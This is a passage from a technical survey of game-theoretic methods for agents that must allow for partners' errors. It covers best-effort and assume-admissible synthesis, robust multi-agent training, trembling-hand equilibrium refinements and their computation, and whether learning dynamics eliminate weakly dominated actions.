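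For example, a robot must deliver a parcel through a door that a separate controller operates. A caretaker unlocks a side entrance only if the door ignores visitors, and the robot has time to try one plan:

| Robot's plan | Door opens on request | Door is always open | Door ignores requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Go without asking | Fails | Delivers | Fails |
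| Ask, then go | Delivers | Delivers | Fails |
| Use the side entrance | Fails | Fails | Delivers |

No plan works in every case, so ordinary synthesis treats the task as impossible. *Best-effort synthesis*, which Benjamin Aminof, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Sasha Rubin studied in 2021, looks instead for a plan that no other plan weakly dominates. Here that means asking or using the side entrance.

Under a best-effort plan, the controller forces success from any point where it can. If it can't, but some behaviour of the environment would still allow success, it acts to keep that possibility open. Once success is impossible, any action will do. A best-effort plan always exists, provided the environment can satisfy the designer's assumptions about it. For specifications in linear temporal logic, the standard language for them, finding such a plan takes doubly exponential time in the worst case,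 as ordinary synthesis does.

Best-effort synthesis doesn't use the other components' aims, so it can't choose between asking and using the side entrance. In 2015, Romain Brenguier, Jean-François Raskin and Ocan Sankur proposed *assume-admissible synthesis*, which does use them. Each component needs an admissible strategy that meets its own specification against every admissible strategy of the others. Suppose the door's specification is to open for anyone who asks and otherwise stay shut. Opening on request always meets this specification, and the other two behaviours are weakly dominated. The robot can therefore assume the door will open on request, and asking is its only suitable plan.

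If every component uses such a strategy, they all meet their specifications. Any combination of suitable strategies works, so separate teams can build the components, or replace one later, without agreeing on details. A Nash equilibrium doesn't allow this, because each strategy in it is a response to particular strategies of the others. But a suitable strategy may not exist. If the door's specification didn't cover requests, ignoring them would be admissible, and the robot would have no guarantee of meeting its own specification.

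Finding the strategies takes polynomial time in the size of the game if each component only has to reach some desirable state infinitely often (a Büchi objective). For arbitrary conditions on which states recur forever (Muller objectives), the problem is PSPACE-complete, which in practice suggests exponential time. Both results are for a game that is already written out, so they aren't directly comparable with the results for best-effort synthesis, which starts from a logical formula.

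The assume-admissible guarantee no longer holds if the door plays a dominated strategy. If the door ignores requests, the robot fails, although the side entrance would have worked. Asking remains the better plan as long as fewer than half of the doors behave that way. The risk of losing the guarantee grows with the number of components. If a component relies on ten others, and each independently plays a dominated strategy in 1 per cent of runs, the guarantee applies in only about 90 per cent of runs. Best-effort synthesis does not lose a guarantee in this way, because it does not guarantee that the robot will succeed.

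### Training against the worst mix of partners

Synthesis needs a precise model of the game. When the game is too large for that, an agent can learn a policy by playing with many partners, but something has to determine how often each partner appears in training. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) uses an adversary to set these frequencies for an agent that must work with teammates it has never met. The agent adjusts its policy to raise its average score, while the adversary shifts weight towards the partners with which the agent scores lowest.

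In theory, the resulting policy has the highest possible worst-case score over the training partners. If every new partner's behavior is within a distance $\epsilon$ of some training partner's, the worst-case score falls by less than $\epsilon T^2 r/2$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $r$ is the largest reward in a round.

Training for the worst score can go wrong if the adversary always picks a hopeless partner, with whom every policy scores the same. Villin and colleagues therefore also train a version on *regret*, the difference between the best achievable score with a partner and the agent's actual score. Regret is always zero with a hopeless partner. But the designer must first work out the best achievable score with every partner.

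Their first test is a three-round prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays each player 4 per round and mutual defection pays 1. A lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. The agents trained with nine partners, and Villin and colleagues tested them with 512 others:

| Training method | Average score with new partners | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case score | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
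| Worst-case regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| All partners equally often | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Copies of itself only | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |

The theoretical guarantee is vacuous here. With $\epsilon=0.5$, three rounds and a top reward of 5, it allows the worst score to fall by up to 11.25, which is more than the entire score of 3 it is meant to protect.

The policy trained for the worst score mostly defects, which secures 1 per round against a partner that always defects. Two copies of such a policy would get 3 each instead of the 12 available from cooperation, which alone would account for a regret of 9. The adversary put so much weight on the pure defector that the agent never learned what to do when a partner cooperates. Villin and colleagues point out that another policy could have the same worst score and do better elsewhere. This is the same problem as with action A, and it arose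 because training gave some partners no weight.

In a larger experiment, pairs of agents cooked and delivered soup in a video game. Villin and colleagues reserved 5 per cent of training for randomly chosen scenarios to keep their score estimates up to date, which also gave every partner positive probability. With unseen partners from their own test set, training to raise the worst score produced an average score of 196 and a worst score of 66. Training with all partners equally often produced 151 and 34, and training only with copies produced 117 and 7.

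These gains are large, but they may not come from robustness alone. The worst-case method also had a higher average on the training partners than equal weighting, 267 against 210, although equal weighting optimizes that average directly. Villin and colleagues suggest that the shifting mix of partners worked like a curriculum and sped up learning. The worst-case score fell from 225 with the training partners to 66 with the new ones. All the runs used one set of training partners and one main test set, so it is hard to tell how much the results depend on the choice of partners.

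### Partners that don't sabotage themselves

A designer can train an adversary to find behaviour that the agent handles badly, instead of reweighting a fixed set of partners. This works in games of pure conflict, where hurting the agent helps the adversary. But in a cooperative game, the adversary learns to ruin the task for both of them. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*.

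Suppose an agent and its partner each choose left or right, and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The partner can also wreck the game, which gives both −1. An unrestricted adversary in the partner's role always wrecks the game, so all the agent's actions do equally badly and it learns nothing. Lauffer and colleagues require the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one policy the agent might use, which rules out wrecking the game. The adversary can still go right when the agent goes left, which teaches the agent to be less predictable. The agent ends up randomising evenly, which guarantees it an average payoff of 0.5 against any partner that meets the requirement.

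Learning algorithms can't easily impose such a constraint directly, so *rational policy gradient* builds it into the training. The adversary trains only to maximise its own reward, in a separate copy of the game with an extra agent called a manipulator. The manipulator calculates how changes in its behaviour would alter the adversary's next learning steps, and how well the altered adversary would do with the original agent. It uses these calculations to steer the adversary towards policies that expose the original agent's weaknesses. After training, the designer discards the manipulator.

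In Overcooked, another cooking game, a standard method for producing diverse teams rewards agents for scoring well with their own partner and badly with others. The agents scored 240 with their own partner and 1.25 with others, which they blocked by standing in front of the plate dispenser. With the manipulator added, they scored 240 with both. The method still found real weaknesses. An agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored 4.6 with an adversary that walked round the kitchen in the opposite direction, because each waited for the other to move aside.

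The evidence that rational training makes agents more robust is more mixed. In a game where two players try to collect coins of the same colour without seeing each other, an agent given ordinary adversarial training scored 0. The rational version scored 0.88 against an adversary that minimised its score and 0.72 against one that maximised its regret. An agent trained only with copies of itself scored 0.96 and 0.16, so rational training did slightly worse against the first adversary and much better against the second. Lauffer and colleagues report that the score-minimising attack finds weaknesses inconsistently, so a high score against it is weak evidence of robustness. Adding manipulators made the diversity method about three times slower. There is also no proof that training converges to policies that satisfy the constraint.

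The constraint is also weaker than admissibility, since a weakly dominated strategy can still be a best response to some policy. For example, a partner might cooperate fully with the policy it trained against and still plan to block the dispenser in a situation this policy never creates. Lauffer and colleagues reduce a related problem by mixing in some training with the agents the adversary will actually face, at a weight of 0.1 to 0.15 in their larger games. Like the 5 per cent in the soup experiment, this gives otherwise neglected situations a small positive probability, whereas an LPS would put them in a later belief.

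The minimax method prepares an agent for whatever errors the designer builds into its training partners, which can include always defecting or acting at random. Rational policy gradient finds partners the designer did not think to include, but by design it excludes behaviour that makes no sense for the partner. An agent trained this way learns to deal with unfamiliar conventions but gets no practice in coping with a teammate that drops one plate in ten because of a fault.

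### Worst cases within types of behaviour

A full worst-case rule ignores evidence about the partner, and an average over exact behaviours needs more evidence than a brief encounter supplies. Bernhard and Knoll (2020), in *Robust Stochastic Bayesian Games for Behavior Space Coverage*, combine the two for tasks such as driving across a junction, where there are only seconds to observe the other driver. They divide everything the other driver could physically do into types, such as ranges of the gap it leaves. The agent assumes the worst behaviour within each type, then weights the types by how well they fit what it has seen:

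$$V(a)=\sum_{k}\Pr(k\mid h)\,\min_{b\in B_k}u(a,b)$$

In this simplified form, $h$ is the history so far, $B_k$ is the set of behaviours in type $k$, and $u(a,b)$ is the payoff of action $a$ against behaviour $b$. The rule is maxmin when a single type covers every behaviour and ordinary expected payoff when each behaviour has its own type, so the number of types controls how cautious the agent is. Bernhard and Knoll report that, in simulated junction and lane-change tasks, their planner succeeded more often than one without the worst-case step and did as well as one that knew the other drivers' true behaviour.

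To apply the rule to Direct and the costly version of Guarded, suppose a reliable type always complies and an unreliable type may comply or err. If the agent gives the unreliable type a probability of 10 per cent, Direct is worth 9 and Guarded 8.7. At 20 per cent, Direct is worth 8 and Guarded 8.4. The agent switches to Guarded at a probability of one in seven, the same threshold as before, but it now needs to know only how common unreliable partners are. If unreliable partners err only half the time, it will switch too early.

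## Computing strategies that allow for opponents' errors

One linear program is enough to check whether any mixture of actions weakly dominates a given action. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknown quantities under constraints that are also weighted sums, and standard software solves large ones quickly. To test an action $s$, take as unknowns the probabilities $\lambda_i$ with which a mixture uses each of the agent's actions $a_i$, and solve

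$$\max_{\lambda}\ \sum_t\Big[\sum_i\lambda_i\,u(a_i,t)-u(s,t)\Big]$$

subject to

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\,u(a_i,t)\ge u(s,t)\ \text{for every }t,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i\lambda_i=1.$$

The constraints allow only mixtures that do at least as well as $s$ against every opponent strategy, and the sum is a mixture's total advantage over $s$ across those strategies. Playing $s$ itself meets the constraints with a sum of zero, so the maximum is at least zero. If it is above zero, the solution is a mixture that weakly dominates $s$, and otherwise $s$ is admissible.

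Suppose a spot check yields 9.4 against Comply and 3 against Err, while Direct yields 10 and 0 and Guarded yields 9 and 6. A mixture that plays Direct with probability $\lambda$ and Guarded otherwise does at least as well as the spot check against Comply if $\lambda\ge 0.4$, and against Err if $\lambda\le 0.5$. Its total advantage over the spot check, summed across Comply and Err, is $2.6-5\lambda$. Within the allowed range, this is highest at $\lambda=0.4$, where it equals 0.6, so the spot check is inadmissible. If the spot check yielded 9.7 against Comply, no mixture would qualify, because $\lambda$ would have to be at least 0.7 and at most 0.5. The maximum advantage would then be zero, and the spot check would be admissible.

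Two linear programs can find a strategy that is both maxmin and admissible. The first computes the highest payoff that a strategy can guarantee. The second maximises expected payoff under a full-support prior over the opponent's strategies, with that guarantee as a constraint. No strategy weakly dominates the solution, because one that did would also meet the constraint and would have a higher expected payoff. This holds for any full-support prior, so an agent with data on its opponent's errors can base the prior on that data.

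### When the order of deletion matters

Each round of iterated admissibility runs the test on every remaining strategy of every player. Every round except the last deletes at least one strategy, so the whole procedure takes polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the payoff table.

In 2005 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some order of weak-dominance deletions removes a given strategy. No known method solves every NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Deciding whether some order leaves each player with a single strategy is also NP-complete, as Itzhak Gilboa, Ehud Kalai and Eitan Zemel had already shown in 1993 for dominance by single actions.

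The earlier game with rows T, M and B shows where the difficulty comes from. Deleting T first leads to the deletion of L, while deleting B first leads to the deletion of R. To find out whether R can be deleted, an algorithm has to delete B while T is still in the game. A game with 30 such choices has about a billion combinations, and each choice can affect which later deletions are possible. Strict dominance avoids the problem because deleting one strictly dominated strategy never stops another from being strictly dominated, so an algorithm can delete them in any order.

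An agent that follows the standard procedure doesn't have to search through orders, so its problem is more likely to be the number of plans. An agent that makes a yes-or-no decision in each of 20 situations has about a million complete plans, and a payoff table needs a row for each. Algorithms for games played in stages therefore use the game tree instead of a table. In the *sequence form*, the unknowns are the probabilities of each sequence of a player's own moves, and their number grows with the size of the tree. For two players with opposed interests, a linear program of this size finds a Nash equilibrium.

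### A Nash strategy after an error

In *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2022) uses a small poker game to show what such an equilibrium leaves undetermined. Two players each put 50 cents in the pot. The first player privately receives a winning or a losing hand with equal probability, then checks (bets nothing), bets $1 or bets $2. After a bet, the second player calls or folds.

In equilibrium, the first player always bets 2 with a winning hand. With a losing hand, it bluffs by betting 2 two thirds of the time and otherwise checks. The second player calls a bet of 2 one third of the time. Nobody should ever bet 1. If the first player does so anyway, the equilibrium restricts the second player's response only enough to make the bet unprofitable, which allows any calling probability from 1/2 to 2/3. The table gives the second player's average gain from the mistake:

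| Probability of calling a bet of 1 | Gain if the first player has a winning hand | Gain if it has a losing hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 5/9 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0.33 |

A second player who calls half the time gains nothing when the first player makes this mistake with a losing hand. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, explain that a Nash strategy in a zero-sum game guarantees only the value of the game, which is the average payoff when both sides play correctly. A player using such a strategy can therefore lose everything gained from an opponent's mistake. In one of their examples, the second player gives up a payoff of 5 this way.

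Admissibility doesn't determine how often to call. Calling more often is better when the opponent has a losing hand and worse when the opponent has a winning one, so every calling probability in the table is admissible.

### Forcing a minimum probability on every action

The standard remedy follows Selten's idea of trembles. It requires every player to use every action with at least some small probability $\varepsilon$, solves the resulting game, and repeats with smaller values of $\varepsilon$. Every part of the tree then has positive probability, so the solution must include a sensible response everywhere.

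Suppose every action in the poker game has the same minimum probability $\varepsilon$. If the first player bet 1 equally often with winning and losing hands, the second player would do best to call every time, but the first player would then prefer to bet 1 with winning hands. In equilibrium, winning hands account for two thirds of the bets of 1, which makes the second player indifferent between calling and folding. The first player will bet 1 that often with a winning hand only if it earns as much as betting 2, which requires a calling probability of exactly 2/3. This probability is the same for every small $\varepsilon$, so it is also the limit.

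Setting equal minimum probabilities determines the outcome, even though it may look neutral. Ganzfried shows that if the minimum for betting 1 with a winning hand is $2\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$, every calling probability from 1/2 to 2/3 is an equilibrium. If it is $3\varepsilon$, the only equilibrium calling probability is 1/2. The result depends on which hand the second player thinks is more likely to produce the mistake, and ranking errors in an LPS requires the same judgment.

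Letting the minimum shrink also discards information about how common errors are. In the choice between Direct and the costly Guarded, the answer is Direct for any minimum below the break-even rate of 1/7. An agent with a reliable estimate of the error rate should keep the minimum at that estimate and does not need to take a limit.

### Treating the minimum as a symbol

Setting $\varepsilon$ to a small number doesn't reliably give the limit as $\varepsilon \to 0$. Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò (2022), in *Last-Iterate Convergence to Trembling-Hand Perfect Equilibria*, note that recovering an exact solution generally requires a value too small for ordinary solvers to handle. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, construct three-player games in which a solution for $\varepsilon=1/2^{2^n}$ can still be far from every perfect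 equilibrium, where $n$ grows with the size of the game. At $n=10$, this $\varepsilon$ is already below $10^{-308}$.

An algorithm can avoid the problem by leaving $\varepsilon$ as a symbol. Payoffs then become polynomials in $\varepsilon$. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the larger of two polynomials is the one with the larger constant term. If the constant terms tie, it is the one with the larger coefficient on $\varepsilon$, and so on through the higher powers. An agent with an LPS compares expected payoffs in the same lexicographic way.

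A *trembling linear program* is a linear program whose coefficients depend on $\varepsilon$ in this way. In 2018, Gabriele Farina, Nicola Gatti and Tuomas Sandholm published a practical method for finding its limit. Every linear program has a solution described by a *basis*, a list of the unknowns that may differ from zero. Once the basis is fixed, ordinary algebra gives their values as formulas in $\varepsilon$. The method solves the program at some numerical $\varepsilon$, then checks whether the same basis remains optimal for all smaller positive values. It reduces $\varepsilon$ and repeats until the check succeeds, and the formulas then give the exact limit. Each step needs only an ordinary linear program, and the number of steps is polynomial.

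To compute how a player should act after an error, an algorithm has to take the ratio of two probabilities before taking the limit. Suppose a player can choose Out, which pays 1, or In, after which the same player chooses Good, which pays 1, or Bad, which pays 0. In *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Ganzfried (2026) calculates that under his perturbation the probability of In is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ and the probability of In followed by Good is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)^2$. Both go to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, so their separate limits don't determine what the player should do after In. The ratio of the second to the first is $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, which goes to 1, so the player should choose Good.

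### Who errs, and when

In the same example, a player that never errs is indifferent between Out and In. A player that might choose Bad by accident prefers Out, however small the risk. Refinements for games played in stages differ in whether they count such risks:

| Refinement | Errors that the agent allows for |
|---|---|
| Extensive-form perfect | Those of every player, including its own later ones |
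| Quasi-perfect | Its opponent's, while the opponent also allows for the agent's |
| One-sided quasi-perfect | Its opponent's, while the opponent expects none from the agent |
| Observable perfect | Only an error that its opponent has visibly made |

An agent that allows for its own errors can choose a weakly dominated plan. In a variant of the example, Good yields 1 if another agent complies and 2 if it errs, so choosing In and then Good weakly dominates Out. But if both agents err with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected payoff from In is $(1-\varepsilon)(1+\varepsilon)=1-\varepsilon^2$, slightly less than the 1 from Out. Out is therefore part of an extensive-form perfect equilibrium. Under quasi-perfect equilibrium, the agent assumes it will choose Good, so In is worth $1+\varepsilon$ and the agent chooses In. Quasi-perfect equilibrium never permits a weakly dominated plan, because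 the agent's plan must be a best response to opponents who take every available action with positive probability.

Which assumption suits an agent depends on how reliable the agent is. If it picks Bad by accident 5 per cent of the time and the other agent errs 1 per cent of the time, In is worth about 0.96, so Out is the better choice whether or not it is dominated.

Farina and Sandholm proposed one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium in 2021 for a machine that plays exactly as intended against a fallible human. Their formulation gives every sequence of $k$ human moves a minimum probability of $\varepsilon^k$. It treats a mistake on the human's second move as infinitely rarer than one on the first, although people may err more later in the game as they tire. Ganzfried explains the formulation's computational advantage. In the machine's linear program, $\varepsilon$ appears only in the quantity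 to maximise, so the set of allowed solutions stays the same as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For extensive-form perfect equilibrium, $\varepsilon$ also changes the constraints.

These refinements can do little to narrow the choice of strategy, as the poker game shows. Extensive-form perfect, quasi-perfect and one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium all allow every calling probability from 1/2 to 2/3, because they allow trembles of any relative size. Extensive-form proper equilibrium, which ranks errors at each decision by how much they reduce the player's payoff, allows the same range.

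Ganzfried proposed observable perfect equilibrium to narrow the choice. After seeing a bet of 1, the second player assumes only that the first player makes this bet with total probability at least $\varepsilon$ and otherwise plays as well as it can. The first player then makes the mistake with whichever hand loses less by it. If the second player calls less than 5/9 of the time, all the mistaken bets come from losing hands, and the second player would do better to always call. If it calls more often than that, they all come from winning hands, and it would do better to fold. Calling exactly 5/9 of the time is the only stable response. It guarantees the second player a gain of 1/9 from the mistake whichever hand the first player holds, which is the highest such guarantee of any equilibrium response.

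This is a sensible choice for a player that knows nothing about the opponent, but it gains less than it could if the mistake has an ordinary cause. Suppose the first player sometimes bets 1 out of habit, equally often with both hands. Calling 5/9 of the time then gains 0.11 per mistake, and calling 2/3 of the time gains 0.17. Calling every time gains 0.33, though no equilibrium allows it. But the first player may notice and start betting 1 with all its winning hands, and the second player would then lose 0.33 more on each of them than in equilibrium play. A player that calls every time therefore needs evidence of the habit and a way to tell when it has changed.

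### Experiments

Linear programs become unwieldy for large games. Kroer and colleagues put the practical limit for ordinary Nash equilibria at about 100 million nodes, based on evidence from 2007. In 2018, Farina, Gatti and Sandholm reported solving trembling linear programs for trees with tens of thousands of nodes. The strongest poker programs of that period instead used iterative methods, which improve a strategy by going through the tree repeatedly.

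Kroer and colleagues added a fixed minimum probability to one such method and tested it on Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker game, enlarged to a ten-card deck. For each situation a player could face, they measured regret, which is how much the player could gain from that point by switching to the best continuation. The highest regret in any situation was about a hundredth of what the same method produced without the minimum, and of what CFR+, a leading algorithm for Nash equilibrium, produced. The minimum slowed early progress towards a Nash equilibrium only slightly.

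The minimum worked best between 0.005 and 0.01. At 0.001, play in rarely reached situations took a long time to improve, and at 0.05 or more, the players' forced mistakes kept regret high. These values suited the algorithm and the game and are not estimates of how often anyone errs.

With a fixed minimum, the method stops short of an exact equilibrium. Bernasconi and colleagues let the minimum shrink during the computation and proved that the result converges to an extensive-form perfect equilibrium. The convergence holds for the *last iterate*, the strategy in use at the end, whereas many earlier methods guarantee only that the average over all rounds converges. To keep the solution unique at each stage, they add a smoothing term of the kind used in quantal response, which must vanish faster than the minimum. They illustrate why with a game in which the first player wants a high number and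 the second a low one:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| M | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For the second player, R weakly dominates L because it does better against B. In the only perfect equilibrium, the second player uses C two thirds of the time and R one third. If the minimum vanishes before the smoothing does, the second player ends up using L one sixth of the time. B then becomes so rare that the smoothed choice no longer distinguishes L from R, just as precise agents under quantal response stop distinguishing Direct from Guarded.

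Bernasconi and colleagues tested their algorithm on two simplified forms of poker, Kuhn and Leduc, and on Goofspiel, a card bidding game. Its average regret across situations was orders of magnitude lower than that of standard methods for computing Nash equilibria. On the usual measure of distance from a Nash equilibrium, the algorithm did best in Kuhn, roughly tied with CFR, one of the standard methods, in Leduc, and did worse than both standard methods in Goofspiel.

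Low regret in rare situations shows that a strategy is ready for errors that follow the computed opponent's pattern of play, but it doesn't measure winnings against an opponent who errs differently. Farina and Sandholm (2021) came closer to measuring those winnings, using benchmark games and an endgame from the match in which the program Libratus beat professional poker players. They reported that one-sided quasi-perfect strategies tended to earn more than plain Nash strategies against imperfect opponents and were faster to compute than earlier refinements. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments published between 2018 and 2026 as evidence that refinements produce better strategies in practice. Ganzfried argues that observable perfect equilibrium should be faster still to compute because its linear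 program is simpler, but gives no running times.

### More players, or shared interests

For two players with opposed interests, the computational complexity of equilibrium refinements is now largely settled. Ganzfried lists nine refinements that one can compute exactly in polynomial time. When the players' interests are not opposed, even an ordinary Nash equilibrium is hard to compute, so researchers ask how much harder a refinement is to compute.

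Zhang and colleagues proved that, in games played in stages, computing a proper equilibrium belongs to the same complexity class as computing a Nash equilibrium. Proper equilibrium ranks complete plans by how much they lose, and there are too many plans to sort, but they found that it is often enough to sort the individual decisions. With 20 separate yes-or-no decisions, an algorithm can rank the 20 possible single mistakes by how much each loses and give them probabilities $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon^2$ and so on. It can then fit the million or so combinations of mistakes around these values without listing them. They extended this idea to general game trees to obtain their result. In a broader class of games, where each player's strategies are the corners of a shape described by linear constraints, computing a proper equilibrium is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

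A mediator makes the problem easier when there are many players. In *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games*, Marchesi and Gatti (2021) study games where a trusted device privately recommends a move to each player on their turn, and players sometimes deviate from it by mistake. They extend trembling linear programs to find recommendations that allow for such mistakes, and the method takes polynomial time for any number of players.

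In work first circulated in 2025, Anagnostides and colleagues study *potential games*, in which a single function changes by exactly as much as the payoff of any player who switches strategy alone. Examples include teams whose members all want the same outcome and drivers choosing routes through shared traffic. Players who keep switching to better strategies must eventually reach a Nash equilibrium, because each switch raises the function. The same process ends in a perfect equilibrium if it treats $\varepsilon$ as a symbol and compares payoffs coefficient by coefficient.

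In the worst case, finding a perfect equilibrium in which no player randomises is as hard in a potential game as finding a Nash equilibrium of that kind, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for either. Anagnostides and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms for some well-structured games, such as traffic networks where everyone travels between the same two points. In some games, ordinary switching reaches a Nash equilibrium quickly while the symbolic version takes exponentially many steps to reach a perfect equilibrium, and in others the symbolic version is the quick one.

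Given the full payoff table of a three-member team, an algorithm can find a perfect equilibrium by picking the strategy combination with the highest payoff after adding symbolic errors, but deciding whether a given combination is perfect is NP-hard. With two players the check is easy, because a perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in admissible strategies, and linear programs can test both conditions. With three players, each player's strategy must also be a best response to independent errors by the other two, and the probability that both err is a product, which a linear program can't express.

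## Whether learning agents give up weakly dominated actions

An agent can also learn a strategy by trial and error, without solving the game. If one of its actions always earns less than another, the agent keeps getting evidence against that action, and most learning rules will abandon it. But a weakly dominated action earns less only when another agent errs. If the other agents are also learning, they err less and less, so the agent may stop getting evidence against the action before it has given it up.

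### Direct and Guarded under replicator dynamics

Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced the replicator dynamics in 1978 as a model of evolution. An action's share of play grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less:

$$\dot x_a=x_a\,(u_a-\bar u)$$

Here $x_a$ is the share of action $a$, $\dot x_a$ is its rate of change, $u_a$ is the action's current payoff and $\bar u$ is the average payoff. The share can be the fraction of a population that uses the action or the probability that a single learner chooses it. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2012) describes the single-learner case. The learner adds up what each action would have earned so far and chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its total. In continuous time, this rule produces exactly the replicator equation.

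With two actions, the logarithm of their odds changes at a rate equal to the difference between their payoffs. A payoff advantage of 1 lasting one unit of time multiplies the better action's odds by about 2.72.

Take the original example, in which Direct and Guarded both yield 10 if the other agent complies, and yield 0 and 6 if it errs. Suppose that erring costs the other agent 1 whatever the first agent does, and that it errs 10 per cent of the time at the start. As it learns, its odds of erring fall from 1/9 to $e^{-t}/9$ at time $t$. If $p(t)$ is the corresponding probability, Guarded's advantage at that moment is $6p(t)$. Over all time, the logarithm of the odds of Guarded to Direct rises by

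$$6\int_0^\infty p(t)\,dt=6\ln\frac{10}{9}\approx 0.63,$$

so the odds themselves rise by a factor of only about 1.88. From an even start, Guarded ends at 65 per cent and Direct survives at 35 per cent.

The outcome depends on how quickly the other agent learns and how often it errs at first:

| Cost of an error to the other agent | Errors at the start | Rise in the odds of Guarded | Final share of Direct |
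|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.88 times | 35% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.13 times | 47% |
| 0.1 | 10% | About 560 times | 0.2% |
| 1 | 50% | 64 times | 1.5% |

An agent whose partner learns fast therefore learns less about protecting itself. This does no harm as long as the partner never errs again. But if the partner starts to err again 20 per cent of the time, a learner that still chooses Direct 35 per cent of the time gets 0.42 less per encounter than one that always chooses Guarded.

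If exploration keeps Err at 1 per cent, Guarded has a permanent advantage of 0.06 and Direct dies out, taking about 77 units of time to fall from one half to 1 per cent. Without exploration, Err, which is strictly dominated for the other agent, would fall as far in less than 5 units.

Whether Direct disappears depends on the total amount of erring over time, so the error rate doesn't need a permanent minimum. If the error rate is $0.1/(1+t)$, the total grows without limit and Direct eventually disappears, although it takes about 2,100 units of time to fall to 1 per cent. If the rate is $0.1/(1+t)^2$, the total is only 0.1 and Direct again survives at about 35 per cent. Laraki and Mertikopoulos point out that errors can recur forever without eliminating a weakly dominated action. This happens if the other agent follows a different learning process and its errors add up to a finite total, for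 instance because they come in ever shorter bursts.

### Theorems about strict dominance

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, prove that a large family of learning rules eliminates strictly dominated strategies. Each learner keeps a running total $y_a$ of what each action would have earned, and chooses the mixed strategy

$$x=\arg\max_{x}\Big[\sum_a x_a y_a-h(x)\Big].$$

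The penalty $h$ discourages the learner from concentrating on one action too early. Entropy measures how evenly the learner spreads its choices, and if $h$ is negative entropy, the rule gives the replicator dynamics. Other penalties give other dynamics in the same family.

The theorem covers strategies that a mixture dominates and strategies that become strictly dominated only after earlier deletions. It holds even when players use different penalties. A learner's own strictly dominated strategies die out whatever the others do, but later rounds of elimination depend on the others learning in this way too.

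In the proof, the gap between the dominating strategy's total payoff and the dominated strategy's grows by at least $\delta$ per unit of time, where $\delta$ is the smallest payoff difference between the two strategies. Under strict dominance, $\delta$ is positive, so the gap grows without limit. Under weak dominance, $\delta$ is zero, so the proof no longer shows that the gap keeps growing. In the calculation above, the gap between Guarded and Direct levels off at 0.63.

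The penalty also determines how fast dominated strategies disappear. Their probabilities shrink exponentially with an entropy penalty but never reach zero, while a penalty based on the sum of squared probabilities eliminates them in finite time. This faster elimination makes the problem of weak dominance worse. If both agents use the squared penalty, the other agent's errors fall from 10 per cent to zero in 0.2 units of time, and the first agent still chooses Direct 47 per cent of the time when those errors stop.

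Learners also abandon strictly dominated strategies when random noise affects the payoffs they observe. In *On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations*, Bravo and Mertikopoulos (2014) show that these strategies die out with probability one, however strong the noise, and at roughly the same rate as without it. The noise in a strategy's running payoff total grows only like the square root of time, while the dominating strategy's lead grows in proportion to time.

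Guarded's lead over Direct shows no such growth. If independent noise keeps entering the two totals and the learner weights them as in the replicator case, the noise eventually becomes much larger than a lead of 0.63. The learner then keeps swinging between choosing Direct almost always and choosing Guarded almost always.

Learners that imitate others have the same difficulty. In Loginov (2019), *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics*, a member of a large population occasionally looks at one other member and copies that member's strategy if its latest payoff was higher. Loginov proves that this rule eliminates any strategy that another single strategy strictly dominates, and repeats the elimination on what remains. Strategies that only a mixture dominates may survive, and so may weakly dominated ones. One of his examples has three strategies, each of which a player may meet:

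| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Strategy 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Strategy 1 weakly dominates strategy 2, but the difference shows only when someone playing strategy 1 has just met someone playing strategy 3. Strategy 3 is strictly dominated and dies out, leaving strategies 1 and 2 to coexist. Under Loginov's equations, the logarithm of the odds of strategy 1 to strategy 2 rises by a total equal to strategy 3's initial share. If all three start equally common, strategy 2 ends with about 42 per cent of the population. Raising the payoff in the table from 2 to 2,000 would change nothing, because imitators in this model notice only which payoff is higher.

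Loginov's argument extends to a weakly dominated strategy if the opponents against which it does worse than the dominating strategy survive. But Loginov also cites a result by Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm that even strictly dominated strategies can survive under most population dynamics that aren't based on imitation.

### Learning with momentum

Laraki and Mertikopoulos found a way to make the evidence against a weakly dominated action last after the errors have stopped. In the ordinary replicator dynamics, a payoff advantage sets the speed at which the odds change. In their second-order version it sets the acceleration, so the odds go on changing when the advantage has gone. A learner produces this behaviour by adding up its running totals a second time. The score of action $a$ is then

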